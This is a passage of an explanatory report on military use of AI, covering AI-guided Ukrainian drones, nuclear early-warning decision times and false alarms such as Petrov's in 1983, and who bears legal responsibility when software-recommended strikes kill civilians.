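Russian crews have also painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse the software. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise but a classifier would need retraining on thousands of new images. The crews could then change the pattern again. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by comparing shape, surface and engine heat, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled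 drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026).

A soldier quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* said that AI can also draw a box around a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. This helps only if the software has identified the target correctly. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, warned that a program trained to recognise military buses must not classify school buses as military ones.

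### What the pilot still does

A pilot with terminal guidance still has to fly through interference, recognise a target, lock onto the right object and notice if the lock slips. The software takes over the final dive, which demands a steady hand. Michael disputes the claim that AI-equipped drones outperform human operators. In his tests, the software struggled with targets that blended into the background, which suggests that a skilled pilot is most useful against such targets.

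Bainbridge's argument implies that pilots who hand over every easy dive may lose the skill to fly the ones the software can't manage, and that recruits who train only with guidance may never gain it. No public study compares pilots trained with and without guidance, so the risk is plausible but unproven. An army short of pilots might accept it anyway, because a recruit who can hit most targets after a short course may be more useful than one still training to become an expert.

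TAF Industries says that the boxes AURA AI draws on the screen reduce pilots' mental load, and they probably do. But a pilot who gets used to checking the boxes may stop searching the rest of the picture, much as people in the gauge experiments neglected their gauges.

Letting software control the final dive does not by itself let one person fly many drones, because someone must still guide each one to its target. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026, reportedly lets an operator choose an object that the software has flagged and leave the drone to attack it. RFE/RL suggests that one operator could then oversee several drones, though it does not report a unit doing so.

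The number one person can handle depends on how much attention each drone needs:

drones per operator = flight time ÷ time each drone needs attention.

If a 30-minute flight needs five minutes of attention, one operator could in principle manage six drones, provided they need attention at different times. If all six flag a vehicle at once and each vehicle will be out of sight within a minute, the operator has ten seconds per decision. The software would have created this time pressure by letting one person watch so many drones.

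### Calling off an attack

With the TFL-1 module on the Kolibri, the operator can shift the aim point or correct the attack until the link fails, 24 Канал reports. After that, nobody can intervene. The drone's lock range is up to one kilometre, which takes about 36 seconds to cover at 100 km/h. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, the drone flies on alone for about 11 seconds. Jamming therefore determines when the operator goes from being on the loop to being out of it.

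An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and a shell does not follow a moving truck. Guided drones compare less favourably with ordinary FPV drones, which usually crash and fail to complete the attack if they lose their link, whereas a guided drone continues. If a soldier tries to surrender or a civilian car pulls alongside during those 11 seconds, the operator may not even see it.

Drone makers can also increase the range at which a drone locks onto its target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes automatic recognition that can lock on from up to 2 km away. The longer range gets more drones past the jammers, but the pilot has to commit up to 72 seconds before impact, when the target looks smaller on screen and there is more time for the scene to change.

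### Autonomy in late 2026

Terminal guidance is in regular use. DroneXL (2026) reported in April that more than 50 Ukrainian military units used The Fourth Law's systems and that the TFL-1 module cost about $70. The Kolibri with TFL-1 has official approval for use by Ukraine's forces, and TAF Industries says that units of two brigades have used the version with AURA AI. No published figure shows what share of Ukraine's drones now carry such modules. At $70 each, fitting all 7 million drones would cost about $490 million.

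There is much less evidence that drones choose targets without a person. DroneXL also reported that Odd Systems was testing versions that fly a planned route and strike targets matching a stored database, with software confining attacks to a set zone. In October Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR it was "not unthinkable" that drones would decide for themselves which targets to designate "some years in the future". He may have meant more flexible judgement than matching a database, but a drone that matches an image and attacks has already selected its target.

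In June 2026, New Scientist reported a stronger claim by a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, that drones with no human oversight had killed a couple of Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has independently confirmed this. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it does so yet. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to stay involved even in the medium term, because an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

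Most public information about Russian systems comes from Ukrainians who examine captured weapons. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, studied a Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* reports that he said AI-equipped strike drones of an unknown type first appeared in the Sumy region in February 2025.

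*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, states as fact that Russia already uses drones and missiles that can lock on automatically and continue after losing contact with an operator. It attributes its claims about weapons that search for and choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera, a processor and software capable of choosing a target, but investigators would also need the drone's flight log or its operator's account to establish that the software chose a particular one.

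## Nuclear warning: how many minutes leaders have

Ukrainian drone pilots hand control to software for the last seconds of an attack. Leaders of nuclear-armed states have minutes to judge whether an attack on their country is real and whether to retaliate with weapons that could kill millions. Since the Cold War, they have depended on satellites, radars and computers to judge whether an attack is real.

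### From launch to impact

A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, broke that time into steps in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the rocket |
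| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–10 | Staff call the president and any advisers they can reach, and the head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates. Ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, the Pentagon transmits the order, and crews verify it and unlock their missiles |
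| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president gets what the other steps leave over:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − conference − transmission and launch
= 27 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 7 minutes.

Other estimates vary widely. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives the president two to three minutes at best in one publication and quotes a maximum of twelve in another. The figures may differ because they count from different starting points. In Blair's timeline, a president whom staff reach just after minute 4 has about twelve minutes before the order must go out, while one who waits for the radars to confirm the attack may have only two.

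Only the ICBMs create this deadline, because Russia knows where their silos are. Blair expects American submarines to start firing 35 to 40 minutes after Russia launches, when its warheads have already landed. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, likewise found that submarines on patrol would survive. It concluded that a president would feel strong pressure to launch within minutes only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy most US nuclear forces or cut his link to them.

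Defenders of the current posture want to keep the option of a quick launch, since an attacker who expects to find empty silos has less reason to attack. They add, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, that nothing requires the president to launch on warning. Critics reply that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that a rushed president might respond to a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack, and proposes giving the president the option to order a delayed response.

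The rules allow a president to wait, but he has to make that choice while officers explain that hundreds of missiles will be lost in ten minutes. Only he can authorise a launch, and Blair notes that advisers on the call just listen unless he asks for their views.

### Submarines and hypersonic weapons

Missiles from submarines can leave far less time. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that an American Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radar first detected it. One fired from the Pacific could arrive with no warning, because Russia had a gap in its radar coverage there and no satellites that could fill it. Russia has since built new radars and satellites, but the missiles are just as fast. In Blair's American timeline, the steps after first detection take about 19 minutes, not counting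 deliberation. A leader with ten minutes in total would have to skip steps, wait until after the first explosions or arrange the response beforehand.

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have a reputation for removing what warning time remains. They differ from ballistic missiles in their route more than their speed. An ICBM's warhead already comes in at around 7 km a second, roughly 20 times the speed of sound, but it arcs through space. A hypersonic glider drops back into the upper atmosphere, where the curve of the earth hides it from radar for longer, and it can turn on the way.

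Suppose a radar stands beside the target. A warhead 1,000 km up comes over the horizon more than 3,000 km away, which at 7 km a second gives over seven minutes' notice. A glider 50 km up comes over the horizon only about 900 km away, which gives five minutes' notice even at the slower speed of 3 km a second.

Those minutes matter because American procedure calls for two kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack. A satellite can see the rocket that launches the glider. But if ordering and carrying out a launch takes ten minutes and radar gives only five minutes' warning, the second confirmation comes too late for a president who wants to launch the ICBMs before the glider hits. Forward radars would help, though the glider's ability to turn also makes its target harder to predict.

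Chambers and colleagues warned in 2019 that manoeuvring high-speed vehicles and advanced cruise missiles might shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that reliable tracking of these weapons was many years off. The cruise missiles are slower, but Blair thought that Russian ones fired from submarines near the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected. They could therefore leave leaders less time than a faster weapon that is detected.

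### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. Soviet radars could give the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system that year to extend this to about 30 minutes.

The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), the most likely cause was sunlight. The satellite watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's plume would stand out against black space. That night the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Its infrared sensors recorded the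 glare as rocket exhaust.

Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive strike, not five missiles. He also knew that the new system had flaws, and radar had not confirmed any launch, though it could not yet have seen missiles that far away. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut" to the journalist David Hoffman.

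His main argument compares how likely the same signal is under each explanation:

odds that the attack is real = odds before looking at the signal × (chance of this signal in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and that 1% of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, while 20% of false alarms look like that. If the screen shows about five missiles, the odds that the attack is real fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. If it shows hundreds, as it would in 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, the odds rise to 0.9 to 1, close to even.

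The second case occurred on 9 November 1979, when someone at the American warning centre in Colorado mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike. Missile crews prepared to launch. Applying Petrov's rule would have led officials to conclude that the attack was real. They discovered the mistake by checking the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

Petrov could not launch missiles himself. He also could not keep the alarm secret, because the computer had already sent it to the General Staff, whose officers appear to have called him for more information. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up. He told his superiors that he believed it was false.

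The Soviet Union probably would not have launched on a satellite warning alone, as the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes. Several command centres stood between his bunker and the political leadership, and Soviet plans relied mainly on absorbing a strike and then retaliating. The most the General Staff could have done was probably to issue a preliminary command readying the forces, which would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden and colleagues, however, write that it is unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. Even if a warning alone could not have led to a launch, a confirmed one would have reached leaders who already feared an American first strike, and they might have put their forces on alert.

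### What a supervisor would need today

Petrov's argument would be weaker now. Chambers and colleagues consider a limited nuclear strike during a regional war much more likely than a massive surprise attack, so a real attack might involve only five missiles. Even a single missile can look like the start of an attack. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket from Norway that resembled a Trident missile, on a path from which a warhead could have blinded those radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, and ended after about eight minutes. Western analysts believe Russia's satellites helped end it by showing that no American ICBMs had left their silos.

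The satellites gave the false alarm in 1983 and helped dispel one in 1995, so a supervisor needs to know how each sensor fails and whether a second one could fail for the same reason. Petrov knew his system was unreliable but had no way of knowing about the clouds over Montana. If software combines all the sensors into a single probability of attack, its supervisor must also be able to check each sensor's reading separately, as American officials did in 1979.

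No country has recorded a full-scale nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to use tests and simulations to train a program to recognize one, and nobody can measure how often it would miss a real attack. Its supervisor would see years of correct "no attack" readings, and people in experiments stopped checking under those conditions. Chambers and colleagues found that the US government's habit of watching for signs of nuclear use had weakened since the Cold War, and that senior advisers seldom rehearsed their part.

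The supervisor also has to be able to reject the machine's warning without losing his job. Petrov believed the investigators tried to blame him for the false alarm because they did not want to admit that the system had gone into service too early.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system in case its leaders died before deciding whether to retaliate. It was officially named Perimeter, and some called it Dead Hand. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials switch it on during a crisis, and it then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions. If it detects them, it tries to contact the leadership, and if nobody answers, it treats retaliation as due.

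Accounts differ on what happens next. RAND, an American research institute, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, says the last link in the chain is a group of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets if leaders had given permission in advance, explosions had shaken the ground and all communications were dead. The rockets would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to missiles in their silos. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on its setting.

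RAND and Hoffman agree that no national leader has to approve the launch at the time, but they differ on whether anyone else does. Hoffman's version fits the testimony of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter and described it as less than fully automatic. But Yarynich was describing the Soviet system. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian missile-forces general, has said that it still functions and that Russia has improved it. He did not explain how, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officers are still part of it.

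*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) recounts that Yarynich told a reporter Perimeter was "very, very nice". His view makes sense because a leader who fears losing the power to retaliate has to decide before the missiles land, while one who has switched on Perimeter can wait and see whether the warning is real. Automating retaliation could therefore give a human more time to decide whether to retaliate. But a false reading might set off the retaliation, and RAND lists a false indication by Dead Hand among its three main routes to accidental nuclear war.

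### Promises of human control

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia joined neither statement.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, America promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers the warning and advice a president receives as well as the order. In the defence policy act for 2025, Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

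These commitments have different standing in late 2026. The Lima statement was not a treaty, so Biden's successor, who took office two months later, has no legal duty to honour it. A posture review states one administration's policy, which the next can replace without a vote. The provision in the 2025 act is harder to remove because that takes another act of Congress, but the provision declares a policy and does not specify how much a person must understand or check before acting.

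A leader can satisfy the Lima statement and still depend almost entirely on machines. Suppose software classifies the missile tracks, estimates their targets and ranks several prepared responses. The president chooses freely, but everything he knows about the attack came through the software, much like the admiral in Bahrain who approved the Vincennes's request to fire with only the ship's own reports to go on. In the United States today, human analysts interpret the warning data before a conference assesses it. When time is shortest, though, the president is most likely to choose from plans that officers wrote long before.

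### Whether AI would add minutes

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning can point to past errors it might have caught. American displays showed a false Soviet attack in 1979 because someone loaded the wrong tape, and again in 1980 because of a faulty computer chip. Software that compared the displays with the raw sensor data every second could have flagged both errors immediately. AI might also track a turning glider across several weak sensors, which would restore some of the time to confirm an attack that the glider takes away. The Pentagon is already replacing much of its nuclear command system, which by one estimate has 250 separate parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

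Using software to assess warnings would give the president only a little more time after a launch. In Blair's timeline, warning teams take three minutes to go from detection to a first assessment. If software took one minute, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But the teams use those three minutes to check whether the alarm is false, so the software would have to be at least as good at catching false alarms.

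Warning before a launch could give leaders hours or days more to decide. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of an adversary's preparations to use nuclear weapons, and AI can quickly sort through large volumes of intelligence. A president who learned of such preparations a day ahead could consult allies, move bombers and send more submarines to sea, and would then have less reason to launch the ICBMs in a hurry.

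Such preparations are extremely rare, so almost all of a warning program's alarms will be false even if it seldom errs. A program that assesses the world once a day and wrongly reports preparations on one day in a thousand will give a false alarm about every three years. Leaders may learn to ignore the alarms, or they may respond by dispersing their forces, which an adversary could mistake for preparations to attack.

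AI could also weaken the two-sensor rule. If a satellite and a radar each gave a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so together in one check out of a million. If a single program interprets both sensors, an error in that program can make both report a false attack, and the chance of a joint false alarm could rise towards one in a thousand. An intruder who got into the program could cause the same false alarm on purpose. Keeping a separate path from each sensor to a human analyst would preserve the protection, but it would use up some of the minutes the software had saved.

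## Who answers for a decision made at machine speed

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so if a false warning led to one, it would be clear who gave the order. An ordinary air strike involves many more people, and when software has recommended the target, each of them can blame someone else or the software.

In an invented case, an army's targeting software labels a warehouse a rocket store and recommends it as a target. The record behind the label is three years old, and a food charity has since rented the building. A captain sees a photograph, the label and a confidence score, and approves the strike after 20 seconds. The bomb kills eleven aid workers. The captain's colonel had ordered the team to clear its queue by dawn, which left about 40 seconds for each target. A military lawyer had approved rocket stores as a class of target the week before but never saw this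 one, and a private company had written the software.

### The duty to check the target

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

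Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. No rule sets a minimum number of seconds for checking a target. A ship's crew with a missile ten seconds away may do everything feasible by glancing at a screen. But the warehouse would still have been there at noon, so the captain could have opened the file, noticed the date and asked for a newer picture. The colonel can't easily plead a shortage of time, because he set the deadline. He would have a better defence if he had good reason to think someone was about to fire the rockets.

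Judges assess officers by what they knew, or could have found out, when they acted. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind his retreating army, and the judges accepted that the situation had looked that way to him. A wrong label could protect the captain in the same way if she had no practical means of discovering the mistake, but in this case the date was in the file.

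### Why carelessness is seldom a war crime

An army that fails to take feasible precautions breaks international law, but that doesn't make any of its members a criminal. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. The captain intended to destroy rockets, so an honest mistake about the facts can clear her, even if a more careful officer would not have made it.

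Her position would be worse if she had known that a third of the software's labels were wrong and had approved the strike anyway without opening the file. Lawyers call it recklessness when a person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, of attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute appears to require more than recklessness, and the United States, Israel and Russia have not joined it.

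In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because none of them had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, and brought no criminal charges.

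National military law can punish less serious faults. An American court-martial, for example, can convict someone of dereliction of duty through neglect. But the prosecution would have to show what a careful officer would have done, which is difficult if everyone in the unit approved targets at the same speed and their superiors praised them for it.

### When a commander answers for others

Under the Rome Statute's version of command responsibility, a prosecutor has to prove that:

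- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
- they committed a crime that the court can try, and the commander's failure to control them properly contributed to it;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or report it.

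The case against the colonel probably fails on the second point. If the captain's carelessness was not criminal, there is no crime for him to answer for. The doctrine would apply if his analysts had approved buildings as targets when they knew the buildings were civilian, and he had read the complaints and done nothing.

Investigators would do better to examine the colonel's decisions. He chose the deadline, and he may also have set the minimum score for the software to list a building, as commanders did with Lavender's threshold. He answers for those choices whether or not the captain did anything wrong, but a criminal court would need evidence of intent or at least recklessness.

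According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. This responsibility means that a commander can't excuse himself by saying a machine decided, though a court won't necessarily convict him when the machine is wrong.

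### The lawyer and the company

Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to have legal advisers available to commanders, but the commander makes the decision. The lawyer in the invented case gave correct advice about rocket stores but none about the warehouse. He might face discipline if the army's rules required him to review each target, but to convict him of a crime, prosecutors would normally have to show that he knowingly helped someone commit one.

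The manufacturer has strong protection from lawsuits, at least in American courts. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued both the US government and the companies that built the Vincennes's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case. American law bars damages claims over the armed forces' wartime combat activities, and the court applied the same protection to the manufacturers.

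A 1988 Supreme Court ruling, Boyle v. United Technologies, gives military suppliers another defence. They can defeat a claim over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The duty to warn could matter most for targeting software. A company that told the army its product never checks the age of a record has a good defence, but that defence is weaker if the company knew this and kept quiet while customers assumed the opposite, though it could still rely on the combat exception.

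### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under principles that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, including conduct that exceeds their orders. An international court could find that the army as a whole had failed to do what was feasible, without choosing between the captain and the colonel, and order the state to compensate the families.

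Such a case is hard to bring to court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority in some form, and national courts usually refuse to judge foreign governments for acts of war. The accused state also controls most of the evidence. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its Minab investigation.

States sometimes settle claims over military attacks. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in 1996 the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The United States expressed regret but did not admit legal liability. The settlement did not establish which errors on the Vincennes had mattered most or punish anyone for them.

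### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that some weapons would leave nobody to blame. His premise was that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that learns from experience, makes its own choices, and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

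Sparrow considered whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose badly, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose its target. The machine did, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

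Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, replied that armies already divide responsibility for the actions of subordinates who make their own choices. Superiors decide which missions to assign and how much freedom to allow, and they answer for those decisions. By the same reasoning, the officers who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible, because they decide where it flies, for how long and what it may attack.

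Sparrow had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a commander takes responsibility for the risk that an artillery shell will go astray, but thought that holding the commander responsible became unfair as a weapon's choices became more truly its own. The comparison with shells holds up better than he allowed. A commander who sends out 200 drones, each with a 2% chance of attacking the wrong thing, can't know which will fail but should expect about four to do so. If nobody has measured the failure rate, the commander has chosen to use an untested weapon, and others can hold him responsible for that choice too.

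This answers the moral question better than the legal one, because there may be no one to convict even when it is clear whose decision caused the deaths. The commander accepted that about four attacks would go wrong, but he did not intend those errors, and courts seldom punish people for accepting a risk.

The warehouse strike has a different problem, because the captain, not a machine, chose the target. A colonel, a lawyer, a company and whoever failed to update the record contributed to that choice. Each of them, like the captain, made a mistake that looks minor by itself. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. Software makes it worse when it adds contributors and hides what each of them did.

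### The operator as a crumple zone

Inquiries can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

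One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover in 1983.

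In the warehouse case, the blame would fall on the captain, because her name is on the approval and the log shows it took 20 seconds. An inquiry that stopped there could lead to her dismissal but leave the deadline and the old database unchanged, and her successor would soon be approving targets at the same speed.

Elish's cases show how operators can attract blame, but she did not count how often they receive more than they deserve. Military inquiries don't always follow her pattern. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's autonomy as well as its crews' procedures, and those disciplined after Kunduz included a general. Blame can also shift from people to the machine, since an officer who had skipped a required check would have a strong incentive to claim that the software had misled him.

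### What a record of the decision should contain

Whether the captain made a real judgment is partly a question of fact, which good records could answer. Some forces can't yet tell whether they used AI in a strike at all. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the Pentagon was pressed about reports that it had used AI in 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, it replied that it could not determine whether it had.

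American record-keeping guidance already points the right way. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that, according to the National Archives, agencies should keep a record of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in a decision. Review times and thresholds matter for any strike, as they did with Lavender, but a useful record would also preserve:

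- the screen as the approver saw it, including the age of the intelligence and any warnings;
- the version of the software and its measured error rate;
- the approver's reason, in his or her own words;
- orders about pace, and what happened to people who delayed or refused a target.

The last of these would best separate the captain's responsibility from the colonel's. If three colleagues had held back doubtful targets without trouble, she was free to do the same, but if the colonel had reprimanded them, his order left her much less choice.

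A series of approvals can reveal more than any single one. Suppose tests have found one in ten of the software's recommendations to be wrong, and the captain has approved 50 in a row. The chance that all 50 were right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she has almost certainly approved at least one mistake. This does not prove that she wasn't thinking, because some mistakes can't be detected from the information an approver has. Investigators would need to check whether the files for the wrong targets contained anything that should have stopped her.

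Time is also an imperfect measure of how carefully someone reviewed a target. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and an expert may reject a bad target in ten seconds. But if the log records an approval before the imagery had finished loading, it would be hard to argue that the reviewer had examined the imagery properly.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

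US policy does not require a person to approve every attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), though many people think it does. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The agency adds in its primer that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports that it does.

The directive relies on other safeguards. A weapon must keep its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. The Pentagon must test it against realistic countermeasures, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the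 review if there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

These rules fit Schulzke's view of responsibility because they focus on the people who approve a weapon and set its limits, but they apply only to weapon systems. The table shows how the directive would treat the kinds of system in the earlier cases if American forces used them.

| System | Who selects the target | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
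|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | The computer, while a crew can intervene | Autonomous weapon under human supervision. The directive exempts some defensive systems of this kind from senior review |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Drone that attacks anything matching a stored image | The software | Autonomous weapon that needs senior review |
| Maven or Lavender | A person, from a list that software recommends | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon system |
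| Chatbot that drafts an intelligence report | Nobody at that stage | Outside the directive |

The software that recommended the warehouse would be outside the directive too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring tools such as Maven under the directive's rules on testing and review. The Pentagon would then have to decide which software to cover, because a program that tracks fuel deliveries also helps a force to attack.

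In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger to troops and allies if new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

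In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, new doctrine on how its forces choose targets, which covers more of what the directive leaves out. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a chapter on the future envisages a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on it. The chapter adds that fast wars and adversaries' own AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

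The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement describes current practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, which describes a possible future. The captain's approval would fully satisfy the Pentagon's statement.

Even existing principles are hard to enforce. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials running ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once forces were using it. Some of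 the projects were in early stages, and ten projects are too few to represent them all. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The September hearing

The gap in the rules for decision support came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but cannot pass legislation. In its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission listed decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and asked whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient.

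The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, witnesses told the commission that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI. The invented captain, for example, could refuse any target but in practice had 40 seconds to find a reason. The witnesses included no serving military officer or software supplier who might have described the disadvantages of a stricter rule in combat.

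### The UN talks

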